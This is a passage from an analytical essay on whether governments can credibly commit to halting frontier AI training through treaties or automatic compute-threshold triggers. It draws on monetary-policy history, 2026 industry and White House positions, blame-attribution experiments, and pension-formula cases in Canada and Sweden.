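The treaty also helps apart from its penalties. If the rival must stop too, the country loses 35 units by halting after the companies have built and 40 by letting them train, so the government would halt without being forced to. Strictly speaking, this isn't self-binding, because the treaty has removed the government's best reason for giving way. A state could join for this benefit alone, even if it completely trusted its own resolve.

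One weakness in applying the model to AI is that Kydland and Prescott assume society has one agreed and unchanging objective, so any departure from the plan looks like a lapse. But if two years of research showed that models past the threshold were safer than officials had feared, a government that let training continue would be acting on evidence. Rodrik and Zeckhauser (1988), in *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness*, give the example of a constitutional ban on budget deficits, which might serve a country well in normal years and badly in a depression.

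A trigger is a little more flexible than a flat ban because it prescribes different responses to different circumstances in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* calls this an activist rule. But a trigger based on a FLOP count would fire even if safety research had succeeded, because that success would not change the count.

### Borrowing discipline from abroad

A government could try to bind itself with an ordinary law. Rodrik and Zeckhauser point out that legislators who can pass a law can also repeal it, although repeal takes a visible act and may embarrass them. A government can make it harder to reverse a decision in other ways, and one of their examples is a fixed exchange rate. They write that a government with a floating currency has "no clear line of shame to step over", and a compute threshold could provide such a line for AI.

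Francesco Giavazzi and Marco Pagano worked out how this might happen with currencies in *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands* (1988), a study of the European Monetary System, whose members agreed in 1979 to keep their exchange rates within set bands. They started from Kydland and Prescott's main example, in which unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government is therefore tempted to surprise people with inflation, but workers anticipate this and demand larger pay rises, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

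A fixed exchange rate makes giving in to this temptation more damaging. If Italian prices rise by 8% a year and German prices by 2%, Italian goods become about 6% more expensive relative to German ones each year, and about 19% more expensive after three years. Italian exporters lose orders, so the authorities have a reason to hold inflation down. Workers can see this and may accept smaller pay rises. This works only if governments don't adjust the exchange rate whenever prices diverge.

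An AI treaty would lack this kind of penalty. Italian exporters lose orders without any foreign official having to punish Italy, but if the US government let a company train past the threshold, other governments would have to decide how to respond. They might restart their own training or restrict trade in chips, but they would also be tempted to do nothing, since punishing the United States would hurt them too. The commitment would therefore depend on foreign officials who have a time inconsistency problem of their own.

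### How foreign pressure works at home

Foreign governments can also change who wins an argument at home. Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with one another at the first level, and at the second, each must get a legislature, a party or powerful interest groups to accept the deal. Putnam called the set of agreements a country would accept at home its "win-set". Negotiators can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

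His main case was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Some officials in each country had already wanted these policies but lacked the domestic support to pass them. The foreign demand gave them an argument, and each leader could show that the other side was also giving something up.

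An American official who wanted an AI halt could use China in the same way. If Beijing made an American halt a condition of its own, opponents in Washington could no longer argue that stopping would hand China the lead. But the American win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified at home, may be small. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything weaker or stronger, but it can also leave no deal that both countries would accept.

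Italian officials used this as a long-term strategy, which they called the *vincolo esterno*, or external constraint. Its best-known advocate was Guido Carli, a former central bank governor who was Treasury minister when Italy negotiated the Maastricht Treaty, which created the euro. Kenneth Dyson and Kevin Featherstone's *Italy and EMU as a 'Vincolo Esterno'* (1996) describes how a group of technocrats used European commitments to strengthen their position against politicians who wanted to spend. To qualify for the euro, the government levied a special "tax for Europe", and its deficit fell from about 7% of national income in 1996 to 2.7% in 1997.

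Carli and his allies were mostly trying to bind other people. A finance ministry that wants discipline can use a treaty to constrain spending ministers and future governments, who may not feel that the constraint is self-imposed. An AI treaty might work the same way if a security agency wanted it and a commerce department didn't. Joining the euro was also popular with Italy's voters and had a deadline, whereas an AI halt would offer voters no comparable reward.

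### Blaming the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and usually attaches conditions, such as spending cuts. Leaders who impose the cuts can then say that the IMF left them no choice. Self-binding and blame avoidance easily overlap here, because the same agreement may both strengthen a reformer against her opponents and give her someone to blame.

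Reasonable evidence suggests that some leaders want the conditions attached to IMF loans. James Vreeland's *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003) discusses Uruguay, whose government signed an IMF agreement in 1990 although it had strong foreign reserves and little need of the loan. The president faced opposition to his reforms, and rejecting them would have worse consequences once the IMF was involved. Putnam had earlier observed that conservatives in 1970s Italy used IMF pressure to win policies they couldn't have won alone.

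The evidence that voters accept this excuse is weaker. Axel Dreher's *The Influence of IMF Programs on the Re-election of Debtor Governments* (2004) found that a programme's effect on a government's chances of re-election depended on economic growth, so governments can't rely on the IMF to shield them from blame. In an extreme case, Greece's Socialist government accepted a rescue from the IMF and other European countries in 2010, and the party's share of the vote fell from 44% in 2009 to 13% in May 2012. The economy collapsed over the same period, so voters may have been punishing the party more for the crisis than for the rescue's conditions, but having powerful foreign lenders to blame did not prevent the party's losses.

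### When the commitment failed

In September 1992, currency traders bet that Britain and Italy would not put up with the high interest rates needed to keep their currencies within the European exchange rate bands. Much like Kydland and Prescott's house builders, they asked what each government would do once staying within the bands became painful. Both countries left the exchange rate arrangement that month.

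Argentina tried a stricter version. A 1991 law fixed the peso at one US dollar, and households and firms took on debts in dollars, which made devaluation far more painful. The commitment lasted more than ten years, but it broke in January 2002 after a run on the banks and deadly riots, and those debts made the collapse worse. High exit costs can therefore make a government keep its promise for longer, but they don't guarantee that it always will, and somebody has to bear them if it doesn't.

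Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol was much quieter. Canada had promised under this climate treaty to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Emissions rose instead, and in December 2011 a different government from the one that ratified the treaty gave a year's notice of withdrawal. The environment minister said this would save Canada from spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign emission credits. Canada's reputation suffered somewhat, but no other country penalized it.

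The MIRI draft's rule that a departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters would be a much stronger commitment if it could be enforced. Rodrik and Zeckhauser observe that contracts are hard to enforce against sovereign states, and it is difficult to imagine who would make the United States or China switch off its own chips. A president might also be able to take the United States out of an AI treaty alone, even though joining may require the votes of 67 senators. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate before, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with a treaty limiting missile defences.

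A more credible arrangement would put something valuable within the other side's reach before any dispute began. Rodrik and Zeckhauser call such things hostages and give the example of a Venezuelan state oil company that invested in Germany. If Venezuela later confiscated foreign oil firms' property, other countries could seize Venezuelan assets in return. In an AI equivalent, each government might keep a large share of its newest chips in a third country that would disconnect them after a breach. Neither government has shown any interest in this, and their militaries would presumably object.

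### Who asked for limits in 2026?

In the United States in September 2026, several AI industry leaders were asking for limits and the president was refusing them. This does not match the assumption in self-binding theory that the government wants a halt and industry will resist it.

The requests began with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. These tools would make a slowdown possible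 without requiring one.

Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if it was international and warned that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved.

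On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the general idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

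Amodei did not think one company's restraint would be enough. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally coordinate on safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, so the claim that none can slow alone is about what they would lose by doing so.

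Other parts of the industry wanted no slowdown at all. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown, and he and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. Nvidia's position is easy to explain, because it sells the chips that a halt would leave idle. Views can differ within a company, though, and Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July letter.

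### Money in the midterm elections

The industry's political spending was divided as well. AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its main donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

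The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not gain Leading the Future an ally.

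The networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the November election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a South Carolina Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", but she lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

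These contests concerned safety laws and data centres, so they are weak evidence about a halt to training. They do suggest that a government facing the industry would have more public support than the theory of self-binding usually assumes. But lobbying can work without winning elections. A company with an idle data centre would mostly need to persuade the few unelected officials who interpret the formula.

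### The White House refuses

President Trump rejected the September proposals within days. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him calling the concerns "a hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he announced a voluntary accord with the companies that included internal and external reviews, and praised their "self-policing". *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he said the same day, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology", which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution.

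David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the AI companies of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules that are supposed to restrain them, typically to keep out newer competitors. He told the companies that they could slow down whenever they liked, and said they feared being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the term was too mild, because the industry had no need to capture rules it had originated.

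A fairly simple answer to Trump's question is that a company may prefer a slowdown by everybody to a race, and prefer the race to being the only one that slows. Such a company would ask for regulation and keep racing until it arrived, but Sacks would expect the same behavior from a company that was bluffing. The details of the proposal a company supports are better evidence of its motives. A halt that leaves existing models in use but stops newcomers from building equally powerful ones protects the leading companies, and the MIRI ban would do this to some extent. If the threshold instead lies just beyond the leaders' current models, weaker competitors can catch up while the leaders wait. An incumbent seeking regulatory capture should prefer the halt that blocks newcomers.

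The president's promise may be no easier to keep than a promise to halt. Garekar reports that in June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It relied on export control law because no AI safety statute existed. A government that promises never to interfere encourages companies to invest, but it may still interfere after a frightening accident. The companies might then have been better off with a threshold they could plan around.

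### Does an industry that asks for limits need to be bound?

The September statements make a treaty look less necessary, since a government that ordered a slowdown would have allies inside the industry, but that support may not extend to a halt. The companies asked for pacing, and a halt would cost them much more. They also asked before any threshold had stopped them, and companies, too, have time inconsistency problems. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had postponed its sale, and directors who answer to new shareholders may be less patient with idle data centres.

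The willing companies lack assurance about their rivals. An ordinary American law could give them that assurance about one another without a treaty and without the government binding itself, but it could not reach China. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. A treaty would therefore be worth most to an American government because it could cover China. That reason corresponds to the last column of the table and has little to do with the government binding itself.

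Such a treaty would also have to satisfy Beijing. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The two countries' win-sets may therefore not overlap now. In late September they agreed only to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count.

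Another, more basic obstacle is that self-binding requires a government that wants the halt now and fears it will weaken later, and the Trump administration does not want the halt now. A future president could meet both conditions, or Congress could try to bind a reluctant president, as Carli's technocrats did with Italy's politicians. If Congress did so, the treaty would be protecting one part of the government from another, and the losing part would immediately look for a way out.

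### Telling commitment from blame avoidance

A government that distrusts itself should want any treaty it signs to be slow, public and difficult to leave. A minister avoiding blame may want the same, because "the treaty leaves me no choice" is a poor excuse if she could easily withdraw. A better test of the government's motive is whether the formula allows quiet exemptions. The minister would like a withdrawal clause that nobody dares to use, and a technical committee that can exempt a favoured company without publicity. A government trying to bind itself would deny the committee that power, or at least publish each exemption with the name of the official who approved it.

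Before the threshold is reached, a government that expects to halt training should discourage companies from building data centres that would be useful only afterwards. If it offers them tax breaks and fast planning permission while praising the treaty, it is either badly organised or planning to give way. The companies' spending is also informative, because they have more money at stake than most observers and better access to officials. Continued construction would suggest that they expect an exemption, though some might be planning to run older models in the new data centres.

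The last sign would be how a minister responded when a company found a loophole, such as splitting one large training run into several that each stayed below the threshold. If she wanted the halt for its own sake, she would ask for an amendment, even though this would make her responsible for the formula again. If she wanted only to escape blame, she could leave the loophole alone and tell anyone who asked that the threshold had not been crossed.

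## Do people blame officials less when a rule decides?

The minister in the invented example gained from a trigger only if it spared her more than half of the blame for ordering the halt herself. Nobody seems to have measured that share for an AI halt. Researchers have measured a similar share for students dividing money, councillors with potholed roads and judges who consult an algorithm, and their results range from most of the blame to none.

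### Handing an unfair choice to somebody else

Later researchers most often start from an experiment in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012). Students in Zurich were put into groups of four, and each group had 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time). The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine points each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two players. He could also let the second player choose, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the other two players could give up a point to take as many as seven points away from the rest of the group. Bartling and Fischbacher measured blame by the points taken away.

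In the main version, with 144 students, first players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, the first player lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Many first players apparently expected this, since 56% delegated when somebody could punish them, compared with 17% when nobody could.

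In another version, more relevant to a trigger, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which produced the unfair split 40% of the time. A formula is more like the die than like the second player, since nobody can take points away from it.

| Version of the game | Points lost for choosing the unfair split directly | Points lost when delegation led to the unfair split | Share of blame that remained |
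|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to a person | 4.27 | 1.31 | 31% |
| Delegation to a person, played ten times | 3.43 | 0.86 | 25% |
| Delegation to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 64% |

We can apply these shares to the minister's example, but only cautiously, because losing a few francs is not much like losing an election. If a trigger protected her as well as a person did, she would keep 31% of the blame and vote for it. If it protected her only as well as the die, she would keep 64%. She would let an automatic halt stand, but she would prefer not to have the trigger at all.

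The results with a die may overstate how much blame a formula would deflect, because somebody who rolls a die doesn't know what will come up, whereas MIRI's drafters knew that existing training runs already exceeded their treaty's limit. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring a player's responsibility for a bad outcome by how much his move raised its probability. In the main version of their experiment, 17% of first players chose the unfair split and another 22% delegated to somebody who chose it, so the chance of an unfair split was 39% before anybody moved. Delegating raised the chance to 40% and the second player's choice then raised it to 100%, so by this measure the second player was responsible for nearly all of the outcome.

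Suppose that passing a trigger raises the chance of a halt to AI training from 5% to 90%, because several companies are close to the threshold. When a company crosses it, the chance rises to 100%. The legislators caused 85 of the 95 percentage points of increase, so they carry about nine-tenths of the responsibility. If the threshold were distant and passing the trigger raised the chance only to 15%, they would carry about a tenth. A trigger would therefore protect legislators from blame best when they didn't expect it to fire, and it would protect a minister who only inherited it even more.

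That minister would still get some blame if she had the power to override the rule. When the first player chose the unfair split directly, the second player could not change it and lost 0.75 points. A first player who delegated the choice lost 1.31 points. Bartling and Fischbacher think the receivers blamed him for giving up the chance to guarantee a fair split.

Two related experiments suggest other ways a rule could fail to protect officials from blame. In *Shifting Blame?*, the person who decided on an unfair split could have a spokesperson announce it. When there was room to shift blame, the receivers punished both people more often and more heavily than when the decision maker spoke for himself. A minister who sends a technical official to explain the halt might likewise increase the blame on both of them. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), one player chose between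 a lottery and a safe payment on another's behalf, and people blamed the chooser for events he was not responsible for. If people blame a chooser for bad luck, they will probably also blame officials for a formula's errors.

### Potholes in Normaltown

Voters know much less about an official's choices than those students knew about each other's. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment with 1,000 people in England. The researchers showed everyone photographs of badly maintained streets in an imaginary town, then gave each of four groups different information about who managed the repairs. Participants then rated how much local politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

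People gave the politicians 80.6 points of blame when they read that the politicians managed the repairs, and 76.4 when they read that a unit inside the local government did. This difference of about four points is statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from half a point to nearly eight. Naming a private contractor instead made no significant difference. Blame was lowest, at 75.4 points, among people who read nothing about who managed the repairs, so telling voters about the delegation did not reduce blame compared with saying nothing.

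The politicians therefore kept about 95% of the blame after delegating, and a minister who kept that much would override the halt. James and colleagues argue that even a modest reduction could help politicians, because people must be very dissatisfied before they complain or vote against somebody. That is plausible, but they measured blame, not votes.

Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross‐cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, hiring a private contractor did reduce blame. The shift was typically weaker in East Asia, as they had expected. A drafter can't learn much from this about which outside body would best protect a minister, because the result for private firms changed between the two studies.

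### When the official follows an algorithm

Legal scholars have long worried that judges will use software to avoid blame. A judge who releases a defendant against a computer's advice looks reckless if the defendant offends again, so it is safer for the judge to follow the advice and point to the score. The minister in the earlier example faced a similar choice after her trigger fired.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), tested both halves of the idea on samples chosen to represent the US population. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed or rejected a recommendation of probation or prison from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

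The first study had 2,765 usable respondents. Compared with the judge who decided alone, the judge who followed the algorithm received more blame, by about 9% of the scale, and the judge who rejected its advice received about 6% more. Both effects were small, and neither was statistically significant in a second study with 1,423 people. Following the algorithm never reduced the judge's blame, even though respondents also blamed the algorithm for its mistake.

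The second study offers a possible reason. Some respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had abdicated his duty to use his own judgment, and they blamed him more. Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is not very robust. Still, these people would presumably think worse of an official who said a formula left him no choice than of one who said he decided on the halt himself.

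The finding on rejected advice matters just as much, because the minister's example assumed that a disaster would bring 50% more blame if it followed an override. Ozer and colleagues found no reliable increase in blame on average when a judge ignored the algorithm, though respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more for this than those with the least. A public warning about an AI system might carry more weight than a sentencing score. But drafters who count on shame to prevent overrides have little experimental support.

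Other researchers have found that relying on a machine does shield people from some blame. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people in Germany solve logic puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine somebody else's pay. The person whose pay was at stake could add or remove up to 40 units of the chooser's money, with ten units worth a euro. Choosers who relied on their own wrong answers still received 8.5 units on average, while those who relied on a machine that got it wrong received 13. Those who relied on another human who failed received almost the same amount as those who relied on their own wrong answers.

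The benefit from the machine was about 44 cents. Feier and colleagues also tested the machine and human groups separately, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether machines protected people better than humans did. Their results seem inconsistent with those from Zurich, where a human delegate took most of the blame and a die took less. The most likely explanation is that the Zurich players profited from the unfair split and the delegate chose it on purpose, whereas nobody in the German experiment gained from a wrong answer. A halt shares features with both experiments, because it is deliberate but the minister doesn't make money from it.

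Surveys about public bodies also disagree. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by an algorithm or by a human (*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, 2025). Respondents held the public organisation no less responsible when the algorithm discriminated than when a human did. Tao, Wan and Wen surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed government less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or helped with it (*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, 2025). Because the two teams asked about different kinds of mistake, their results don't show that a trigger could shield the Chinese government better than the Dutch one.

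The Dutch respondents assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outsider had. If the same holds for formulas, people would blame a minister less if an international body had written the threshold than if her own department had.

### Rules that demand painful cuts

The closest experiment on binding rules, as opposed to algorithms that advise judges, concerns government budgets. Aspide ran it in Italy, where austerity is widely unpopular, and describes it in *International fiscal rules and domestic support for austerity*. She told people about a new fiscal rule that required austerity, and varied whether the rule was national or European. The source of the rule didn't affect their support for austerity. Leiden University (2025), where she wrote her dissertation, reports that she concluded politicians can't use European commitments to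 make unpopular cuts look legitimate.

This is somewhat indirect evidence against the idea of borrowing authority from a treaty, because Aspide measured support for the policy rather than blame for the minister. An Italian could dislike the cuts as much as ever and still think the minister had no choice. Earlier researchers found that international commitments raise support for costly policies on the environment and human rights, but Aspide suggests that the effect fades when a policy directly hurts people's own finances. An AI halt would not directly cost most households money, so it may be closer to environmental regulation than to a pension cut.

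Blaming a foreign body can also backfire. In *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) presented 1,724 Germans with hypothetical bank failures. A taxpayer-funded bailout reduced support for the governing parties by 12% to 18%, and the loss was worse when the EU dominated bank supervision. They admit that Germany was the least likely place to find successful blame-shifting. But there is also only weak evidence that voters excuse governments that act on the orders of the International Monetary Fund.

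Voters are also selective about whose explanation they accept. In an experiment by Hobolt and Tilley (2013), British voters' views of who was responsible depended partly on how they already felt about their government and the EU. They responded to information from the national government but ignored what EU officials told them. Similarly, if an international technical body announced that a company had crossed the threshold, few people might listen until the minister repeated the announcement. She would then appear involved in the decision, which she had hoped to avoid.

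### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments included an official who wrote a numerical rule, left it alone for some years and then faced the people it hurt. Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing the same AI halt to several groups and varying whether the minister ordered it, wrote the formula that caused it or inherited that formula from an opponent. Other groups could read that the minister overrode the formula, with some told that an accident followed and others that none did.

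Such a survey would share some weaknesses with the existing studies. The 4.27 points that selfish players lost in Zurich were worth only about ten dollars. The officials in the surveys were imaginary, so respondents had no party loyalty to them and no savings at stake.

The respondents also read a short, neutral account of who had decided what. After a real halt, the public would instead hear the companies name the legislators who had voted for the formula, and the government blame the formula. I expect the companies would win that argument, because a recorded vote is easier to show on television than the workings of a FLOP threshold, but no experiment here settles the question.

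A more basic difference is that every one of these experiments started with something most people would call bad, such as a selfish split, a dangerous road or a death. People may not see an AI halt that way.

### Would a halt be unpopular?

Americans were uneasy about AI in 2026. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC (October 2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research centre, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, Our World in Data (November 2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. A September Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

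These questions are about speed and fear, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only warning labels. The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 US adults about something closer to a halt in a survey published in October 2025. Of those adults, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such limits, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

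Taken at face value, the polls count against the blame-avoidance theory of triggers, which assumes that ordering a halt loses votes. If 64 voters in 100 favoured a halt and 20 opposed it, a minister who ordered one would lose votes overall only if opponents were more than three times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue. That is possible, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Otherwise, she would do better to order the halt herself and take credit for it, which an automatic trigger would prevent.

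The people with the most to lose, chiefly the companies and their investors, are few and well organised. The workers who build and equip data centres would lose contracts too. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for measures that impose costs on a small group and benefit everybody, because they usually pass only if somebody makes a career of rousing the wider public. Some of the losses would spread more widely, since millions of people own shares in AI companies through their pension funds and might notice the fall even if they know little about AI.

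In September President Trump refused a slowdown, which suggests that public unease alone does not decide what officials do. He may have disagreed about the danger, and he may also have cared more about growth, China and the stock market than about what most adults told pollsters. A trigger seems less useful to an official who mainly fears companies and investors. A formula can hide a decision from voters who pay little attention, like most of the people in these surveys, but Nvidia's lawyers would know who wrote it. The formula might still reduce companies' anger a little by treating them all alike, so that none could complain of being singled out.

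### Support that nobody has had to pay for

One objection to the polls is that people answer them before they have lost anything. In October 2018, a poll in Washington State found that 50% of voters favoured a proposed fee on carbon emissions and 36% opposed it. Opponents, mostly oil companies, spent more than $30 million on a campaign about what the fee would cost, and 57% of voters rejected it the next month.

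That comparison probably exaggerates the danger to an AI halt, because drivers would have paid the carbon fee at the petrol pump and a halt has no equivalent charge. AI companies also did badly when they spent money on the 2026 midterms, and communities turned down data centres that would have brought them construction work. But a carbon fee raises money for a government to spend, while a successful halt produces nothing visible. Each month without an incident also makes it easier for a company to argue that there was never any danger.

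Support may therefore be highest when legislators pass the trigger and lowest some months after it fires. An official could sensibly claim credit for passing it and hope to avoid blame after it fires, but the experiments give her little reason to expect that she will, especially if voters remember her claiming the credit. Suspending the rule would also be simpler than persuading voters that it was to blame. In 2008, the German government suspended part of its pension formula to give pensioners a larger increase.

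## Do automatic rules hold once they begin to hurt?

Germany's 2008 suspension was small. A retired worker with a pension of €1,000 a month got a rise of €11.00 instead of €4.60. The government kept the formula and promised to make the missing deductions later. Weaver calls this erosion, meaning that politicians weaken an automatic rule through overrides, suspensions or amendments without repealing it. He worries about erosion more than repeal because politicians are reluctant to entirely give up a formula that takes years to negotiate and still protects them from future blame.

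Blame avoidance explains why politicians adopt such formulas, but it also gives them a reason to interfere. When a cut is about to happen, a politician can claim credit for stopping it. In the earlier example, the minister let the halt stand because she expected 6 units of blame for doing so and 15 for overriding it. If overriding it also brought her more than 9 units of gratitude, she would cancel the halt. Domestic rules on pensions, budgets and doctors' fees give some idea of how often the gratitude is large enough to make politicians interfere.

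### Canada's dismissed actuary

The Canada Pension Plan pays benefits based on what people contributed while they worked. In 1995, its chief actuary estimated that the fund would run out by 2015 and that contributions would then have to reach 14.2% of pay by 2030. Two years later, the federal government and eight of the ten provinces agreed on a rescue that raised contributions from 5.85% to 9.9% over six years.

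Few people noticed that the law also contained the fail-safe mentioned earlier. If the actuary projects a long-term shortfall, federal and provincial ministers have about a year to agree on a remedy. If they don't, contributions go up enough to close half the gap, and pensions stop rising with inflation for three years.

Before the first report was due, preliminary figures from Bernard Dussault, the chief actuary, suggested that contributions would have to rise by 0.1% of payroll, or about $30 a year on a salary of $30,000. The government dismissed him in 1998. Dussault said that finance ministry officials had pressed him to change his assumptions. The government maintained that the dismissal had nothing to do with his conclusions, which Weaver did not find very convincing. A consultant then finished the report, using assumptions that some critics thought too optimistic, and found that the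 plan was overfunded by 0.1% of payroll.

The two estimates were only 0.2% of payroll apart, a tiny difference for a forecast that runs for decades, but they fell on opposite sides of the trigger. Small differences in measurement would matter just as much under an AI threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, and one way of counting gave 1.02 × 10²⁴ for a training run while another gave 0.98 × 10²⁴, the developer and any minister who dreaded the halt would have good reason to argue for the lower count.

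Later Canadian reports showed a surplus and caused no controversy. The rule was still in place when Weaver published his study in 2011, but it had not yet hurt anyone, because no Canadian politician had ever had to let the cuts go ahead.

### Sweden's brake and the 2010 election

Sweden's pension rule did hurt people. Under the system introduced in 1999, contributions are a fixed share of pay, so any shortfall has to come out of pensions. Each year, officials divide the system's assets by its liabilities to get a "balance ratio". The assets are the value of future contributions plus buffer funds, which hold a lot of shares. If the ratio falls below 1, a mechanism Swedes call the brake reduces pensions.

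In a normal year, pensions rise in line with average incomes minus 1.6%, because pensioners have already received that part of the growth through a higher starting pension. If incomes rise by 2%, a monthly pension of 10,000 kronor becomes about 10,039 kronor. When the brake is on, officials also multiply the result by the balance ratio. At a ratio of 0.97, the same pension would instead fall to about 9,738 kronor.

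In 2008, the buffer funds lost 194 billion kronor, more than 21% of their value. Officials expected the brake to cut pensions by 3.28% in 2010, and a general election was due that September. Erik Åsbrink, a former Social Democratic finance minister, suggested putting 200 billion kronor of public money into the system. He asked whether the five parties behind the reform were ready to face 1.6 million pensioners while other parties offered them something better.

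Those five parties (the Social Democrats and four centre-right parties) had kept their negotiating group going after the reform passed. They rejected the extra money and agreed to value the buffer funds at a three-year average, so that only about a third of the 2008 loss would count at first. This roughly halved the brake's effect in 2010, to about 1.7%. Incomes had also barely grown, so pensions still fell by about 3% that year. In 2011, after the election, pensions fell by another 4.3%. The government also cut income tax for people over 65, which shifted part of the loss from pensioners to the general budget.

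Pensions did not fully catch up until 2018. Johnsen and Willén (2021), in *The effect of negative income shocks on pensioners*, put the average loss over the whole period at about $5,800, or four months of public pension. The poorest pensioners lost nothing, because the brake did not apply to the guarantee pension, a minimum the state pays to people with low earnings-related pensions.

Observers disagreed about how well the rule had held up. Weaver saw substantial resilience, since the parties added no new money and averaging arguably improved the formula by making it less volatile. *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*, a brief from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, was more sceptical, concluding that politics can affect even automatic adjustments. Weaver and Willén (2014), in *The Swedish pension system after twenty years*, also found that electoral pressure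 had affected the system. These judgments are compatible, because the brake imposed a loss that most politicians would never have voted for, but the parties postponed much of it until after an election.

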